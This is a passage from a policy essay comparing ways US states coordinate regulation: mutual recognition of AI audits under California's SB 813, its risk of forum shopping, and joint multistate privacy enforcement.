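Under mutual recognition, a state accepts compliance with another state's law as compliance with its own. SB 813 includes a modest version, requiring California's agency to try to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. This would save a developer from paying for two audits of the same model, but it risks letting companies choose the most lenient state's auditor. A state could reduce that risk by recognising only laws at least as strict as its own, which would require someone to compare the laws.

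Joint enforcement is the easiest of these remedies, because no legislature has to act. In April 2025 California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states formed a consortium to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That September, California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly contacted businesses that appeared to ignore browser signals telling them not to sell users' data. By working together, small offices can pursue a company that none could take on alone. A company also has less to gain from moving or from treating one state's residents worse. But the laws stay different, and the people affected get money only if officials seek it for them.
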